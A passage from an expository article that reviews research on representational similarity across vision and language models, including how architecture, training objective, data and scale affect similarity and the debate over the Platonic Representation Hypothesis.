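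It is less clear that the cause is learning without labels. The two masked autoencoders also trained without labels, by reconstructing images, but they clustered with the supervised ConvNeXt and Swin models. The other self-supervised models all learned to give matching representations to altered versions of the same image. That task, or the alterations themselves, may make these models alike.

The clusters also depend on the similarity measure. Wu and colleagues obtained them by combining seven measures, using a method from genomics that strengthens links several measures support. Representational similarity analysis alone gave only a coarse division between convolutional networks and transformers, so the same models and images can seem to support either side of the dispute. The clusters can also change with the images. On CIFAR-10, the supervised models formed the same clusters as before,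 but the self-supervised models did not.

Wu and colleagues also measured how well each method separates families of models, using

d′ = (mean within families − mean between families) / √(½(variance within + variance between))

The result was 3.95 for representational similarity analysis, 3.91 for linear CKA and 1.02 for a form of canonical correlation. These figures help choose a measure, but they can't settle the dispute, because each family is defined by both its architecture and its objective.

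### Different images, layers and questions

The transformers in Sirikova and Chan's study were trained with labels, on images alone, or on images with text, but they formed one cluster. A shared training objective therefore can't explain the clustering, which is reasonable evidence that architecture matters.

The importance of architecture relative to objective is harder to judge. To illustrate the divide, Sirikova and Chan contrast ResNet-50 and DINOv2 with two small transformers, DeiT-Tiny and ViT-Tiny. The first pair differs in architecture, objective and data, while both models in the second pair learned from labels. A fairer test would compare ResNet-50 with DeiT-Tiny, since both learned to classify ImageNet images. Sirikova and Chan report that pairs from different families consistently scored lower. That would include ResNet-50 and DeiT-Tiny, so architecture probably still has some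 effect.

The comparison used 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, enlarged to each model's input size, on the assumption that CKA is relatively insensitive to the choice of inputs. Ciernik and colleagues' results contradict this assumption. CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, and enlarging such small pictures makes them blurry, which might affect the two architectures differently. Repeating the comparison with ordinary photographs would show whether the divide persists. In a separate analysis on ImageNet-style photographs, CKA and Procrustes gave substantially different results for four of 21 pairs.

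The choice of layers may explain some of the conflict. Sirikova and Chan used activations from layers throughout the networks, whereas Chanda and Madiraju, Wu and colleagues, and Ciernik and colleagues based their main comparisons on final or near-final representations. The experiments with ResNet-50 showed that changing the objective mostly affects the last layers, so studies of those layers will tend to find that the objective has a larger effect. Architecture could matter more in the early and middle layers of the same models.

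Ciernik and colleagues measured consistency, which is the correlation between the similarity scores of the same model pairs on two image sets. If three pairs score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on photographs of flowers and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on photographs of cars, the consistency is perfect, although every score has changed. In the study, self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, but models trained on images with text had the most similar representations. A result about consistency therefore doesn't show which factor has more influence on the representations.

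To check their result, Ciernik and colleagues chose six models that combine three kinds of objective with two architectures, ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer. They compared each model with the wider collection and found similar patterns for both architectures, so architecture probably does not explain the effect of objective on consistency. Training data could still explain it, because the six models were not trained on the same images.

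In another test, they held the objective fixed and trained four convolutional architectures once on ImageNet and once on the scene dataset Places365. The models trained on Places365 had more consistent similarities, so the type of training image also affects that consistency.

The models collected by Wu and colleagues would allow a better test of the original question. A researcher could take ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, each trained with labels, DINO and MoCo. These six models form 15 pairs:

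- Three pairs have the same objective and different architectures.
- Six have the same architecture and different objectives.
- Six differ in both.

The researcher would compare the average scores of these groups at several depths and on two image sets. They would also train at least the two supervised models a second time, with different seeds, to get a seed baseline. The training recipes would still differ, so the result would apply to architectures and objectives as people usually train them.

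### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The dispute over convergence began in 2024, when Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that neural networks trained with different objectives, data and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this comparison, pictures and texts are shadows of the same world.

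Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks should narrow the choice. Larger models should be more likely to reach the best remaining representation. Deep networks also tend toward simple solutions, which should narrow the choice further.

Besides finding closer agreement among strong vision models, they compared vision models with language models, giving the language models captions and the vision models the matching pictures. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with the vision models. Both comparisons ranked models by performance, which usually improves with size but also depends on data and training.

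The highest overlap between language and vision models was about 0.16, with ten neighbours and about 1,000 inputs. At that score, the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. "Converging" could mean that scores are rising or that they will eventually approach 1, and the evidence supports the first claim much better than the second.

### The replies of 2026

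Gröger and colleagues argued that some of the apparent convergence was an artifact of measurement, because larger models have more and wider layers. After null calibration, the trend in measures of overall geometry such as CKA largely disappeared, but neighbour overlap between vision and language models remained significant. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

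In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues also questioned the evidence from nearest neighbours. The overlap between vision and language models' neighbours fell substantially when the researchers used much larger sets of inputs. This makes sense if the models agree mainly on broad categories. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a poodle may be just the other dogs. A million photographs would include thousands of dogs, so two models would have the same ten neighbours only if they also agreed about breed, pose or background.

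Models may still partly agree when their score is lower on a larger set. With ten neighbours, the overlap expected by chance also falls a thousandfold between 1,000 inputs and a million. The researcher can instead keep the number of neighbours at 1 per cent of the inputs, which means 10 out of 1,000 or 10,000 out of a million. If the overlap then stays about the same, the models still agree at the coarse level, and the original score fell because ten neighbours measure finer detail in a larger set.

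Results on convergence also depend on the subject of the images. For each pair of models, Ciernik and colleagues compared CKA with the difference in accuracy. On ImageNet, many pairs performed well despite dissimilar representations. They found no such pairs in the narrower datasets they examined as examples, such as flowers or pets. They suggest that varied images offer more ways to classify them correctly, for instance by using the background. They conclude that whether the hypothesis holds depends on the dataset.

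Shi and colleagues attribute the conflict to different criteria. Two models can meet a criterion based on neighbour lists but fail one based on distances, so two studies can reach opposite conclusions about convergence without either having made an error. Stretched distances also don't fully account for the mismatch between pretrained models, and Shi and colleagues leave open whether models are converging in their overall geometry.

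### What else changes with size

This debate has mostly been about how to measure similarity. Even a perfect measure would not show that size causes convergence, because larger released models are also usually newer and trained on more data. Many language models were also trained on the same public web pages, and recent ones may have been trained on text generated by other models. Null calibration does not remove these influences, because the similarity they create is real.

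Suppose two small language models from 2021 have a similarity score of 0.3 and two large ones from 2026 score 0.5. If the older models learned from separate book collections and the newer ones from much the same web text, the data could explain the whole increase. The regression by Bangachev and colleagues has this problem, because it could not reliably separate release year from the amount of training data. Model families also complicate comparisons, because a developer may train five sizes with the same recipe and dataset. Comparing the larger ones with each other then shows little about whether separate projects converge.

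Captions can confound comparisons of vision models in a similar way. In Ciernik and colleagues' collection, training on captions was associated with both the largest datasets and the highest similarity. If caption-trained models are also the largest and best in a study, an effect of captions can look like an effect of scale.

### A test that separates size from the rest

A researcher could use the PolyPythias language models to separate size from several of these factors, because all ten runs at each size used the same data for the same number of steps. The researcher could use null calibration and a large set of captioned pictures to compare them with one fixed vision model trained without text, such as DINOv2. If overlap rises with size in most of the ten runs, the reason cannot be newer data or more data.

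The saved checkpoints would also show the effect of more training at a fixed model size. They are not quite equivalent to models trained on less data from the start, because the learning rate usually falls towards the end of a run, after intermediate checkpoints are saved. The comparison is also limited to small models, as the largest has only 410 million parameters.

Testing whether language models converge with one another requires two datasets, A and B, with as little text in common as possible. The researcher trains small and large models on each dataset, with at least two seeds and the same number of tokens. At each size, the gap between the seed baseline and the score for different datasets measures the effect of the data. The baseline has to be part of the calculation because earlier work found that wider networks are more similar across seeds. In this invented example, the large models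 could give either of two results:

| | Small models | Large models, first possibility | Large models, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, new seed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Different data | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The score between models trained on different data rises in both cases. In the first, it rises only as much as the seed baseline, so larger models are more reproducible but the choice of data matters as much as before. In the second, the gap between the score and the seed baseline almost disappears, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts.

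DataDecide comes close to providing the necessary models, but its larger models also train on more data. The researcher would have to compare checkpoints from models of different sizes after the same number of tokens, and measure how much text the chosen datasets share.
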